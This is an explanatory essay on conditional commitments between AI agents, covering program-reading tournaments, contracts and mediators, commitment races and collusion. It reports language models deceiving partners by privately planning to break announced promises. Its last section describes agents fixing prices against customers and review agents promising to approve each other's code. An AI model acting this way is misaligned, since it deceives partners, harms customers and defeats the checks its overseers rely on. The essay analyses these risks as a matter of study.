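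Promises can also be written in ordinary English instead of code. In Glass's game, one player reads another's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum of money with them or keep it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both strategies and works out what the first player would do. Glass ran a tournament in which each of nine strategies played the other eight and a copy of itself. A strategy of sharing with anyone who would share in return received a share in eight of its nine games, compared with five for always sharing and one for always keeping the money.

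When the strategy of sharing with those who would share was paired with a copy of itself, sharing and not sharing were both consistent with the text. Claude chose to share, but it relied on judgement, and no equivalent of Löb's theorem guaranteed the result. The payoffs also favoured generosity, since receiving one share made up for giving about five.

Even strategies meant to promote cooperation could clash. One strategy refused to share with anyone who rewarded selfish players, so it took from the player that always shared. Another refused to share with anyone who would take from that player. As a result, the two strategies took the money from each other. Agents from different developers could clash in the same way if they followed different rules about whom to punish.

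### Contracts and mediators

Agents can also change the payoffs by agreeing to a contract that transfers reward between them under stated conditions. Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and colleagues proposed this for agents that learn by trial and error, with the simulation carrying out the transfer.

Suppose the two developers agree that anyone who builds alone must pay 3 to the other. If B refrains, A now gets 0 by refraining and −1 by building. If B builds, A gets −7 by refraining and −8 by building. A should refrain in either case, so it no longer has to predict what B will do. Any payment above 2 would have this effect.

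Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that some contracts of this type can rule out every equilibrium in which total welfare is lower than it could be, but may divide the gains unequally. They also ran the broadest comparison of such arrangements between language models, testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and were told to maximise their own points.

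In some games, the agents could let a mediator with a published plan choose for them. Typically, the mediator would cooperate on the agents' behalf if all of them delegated, and otherwise defect for those who had. This resembles a threshold pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs. In other games, the agents could sign a contract for payments. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the agents voted, then played under the winning proposal.

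The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, from 0 per cent if everyone defects to 100 per cent if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users switched to better-performing models.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with a long record of past partners | 23% | Not measured |
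| Reputation, with a simpler record | 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | Almost 100% |

The newer models nearly always defected without an arrangement, and when they had one, they usually gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. This is encouraging for conditional pledges, because the agents did not need to care about each other to cooperate. But Tewolde and colleagues point out that everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under all these arrangements, as it was when two developers each said "I will if you will".

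The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, did not consistently delegate to the mediator that had won the vote, which largely explains why contracts did better at first. In a separate stag hunt, where the agents needed only assurance that the others would cooperate, contracts failed to solve the problem for those two models. An arrangement that works for capable agents may therefore fail if it includes less capable ones.

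The experimenters' software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan. So the results show that language models can write and accept useful commitments, but not that anyone could enforce them outside a laboratory.

When nobody enforces a promise, the results are worse. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models make a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds of six games. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had privately planned more than 90 per cent of their departures from what they announced. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every promise in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which led to payoff differences that began in the first round and lasted until the end.

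Telling a model that a promise is binding is not enough either, because an agent dealing with a stranger would have to find out whether the agreement existed. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts stating that the other party has signed a legally binding agreement, with independent verification and damages for breaking it. Such prompts can test how a model responds to a commitment it believes in.

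These experiments do not cover the latest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after all the studies. The models that played in *CoopEval* all date from 2025 or earlier. Glass used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but only to judge his strategies a second time. More capable models will probably read code better, but they may also be better at writing code that misleads a reader.

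### Is that the program that will run?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents could read the short Python programs they exchanged, but the language model that wrote those programs is much harder to inspect. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet turn those into rules that would prove what it will do. Two developers could exchange their models' weights in full and still not know whether the models would keep a promise.

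A developer could get around this by putting a small, readable program between the model and its actions. In the valve example, the program could hold the only key and release it only under the agreed conditions. The promise would then hold whatever the model decided, and other agents would need to understand only the program.

They would also need to know that it was the program in use. *Conditional Recall* (2025) identifies two weaknesses of commitment by code: other parties may be unable to inspect all of the code, and its owner may change it after the inspection. Tennenholtz avoided these problems by assuming the players would submit their programs to a shared computer. Rival developers would need someone they both trusted to run that computer. Alternatively, a tamper-resistant chip could issue a signed statement of which code it had loaded.

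The checks wouldn't have to be perfect. Secretly replacing the program has the same payoffs as running a secret project during a pause, so any chance of discovery above 20 per cent would deter A.

A harder problem is that a program binds only itself. A developer could submit a program that promises not to build a system, run it exactly as promised, and have another agent or a team of people build the system instead. Rivals would still need to check the developer's data centres and question its staff. Commitments in code are therefore most useful when the program controls the only way to do what it promises not to do, as with the key to the valve. No program has that control at a company that trains AI models.

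### Hurrying to commit first

The lopsided arrangements in the earlier table give agents a reason to commit quickly. Suppose A commits to building unless B accepts the lottery that gives A a 70 per cent chance of building alone. If B has not yet committed to anything, it does better to accept and get −7 than to refuse and get −8. A then gets 1.4, which is more than it would get from equal restraint. But B can reason the same way. If each makes this demand before learning of the other's, the demands conflict, both build, and each gets −8.

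In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, described this danger as a commitment race. An agent can gain by binding itself before thinking carefully about a rival's position, because an agent that already knows of its rival's commitment may have to give way. Software makes the danger worse because an agent could bind itself in a fraction of a second to terms its owner has never seen, whereas companies take weeks to negotiate.

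B could discourage such demands by committing itself to refuse some of them. If B refuses A's demand with probability *r*, A expects

1.4(1 − *r*) − 8*r* = 1.4 − 9.4*r*.

If *r* is above about 15 per cent, this is less than the 0 that A would get from equal restraint. B can therefore accept the demand more than four times in five and still make it unprofitable. But this works only if A knows B's policy before committing and both agree that equal restraint is fair. If A is ahead in the race and thinks it deserves more, each may see the other's terms as unfair. The owners could instead agree that no commitment counts before a set date, so that neither agent gains by committing early.

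### Agreements against the user

All of these methods work whether or not the cooperation is good for anyone else. FairBot works the same way whether the two programs are agreeing to stop a dangerous project or to cheat a customer. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their arrangements could support collusion, and recommend using them with caution.

Prices are the most obvious case. Suppose two agents sell the same product for different shops. Each shop pays 6 to supply it, and customers will pay up to 10. Competition would push the price down towards 6. But if each agent commits to charging 10 as long as the other does, and to matching any lower price, neither gains by cutting its price, and customers pay almost 4 more. The agents would not need to meet in secret, and each shop's owner might have asked only for the highest possible profit.

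Agents that check each other's work could also make conditional commitments. Suppose a developer has two agents review each other's code and rewards each agent when its own code passes. Each could commit to approving the other's code if the other approves its code in return. The two agents at the valve could likewise commit to opening it together.

A developer can reduce this risk by deciding which agents may make commitments to each other. Agents negotiating for different owners may need to read each other's code and make binding commitments, with a record that both owners can inspect. An agent that checks another agent's work should not be able to make promises to that agent.
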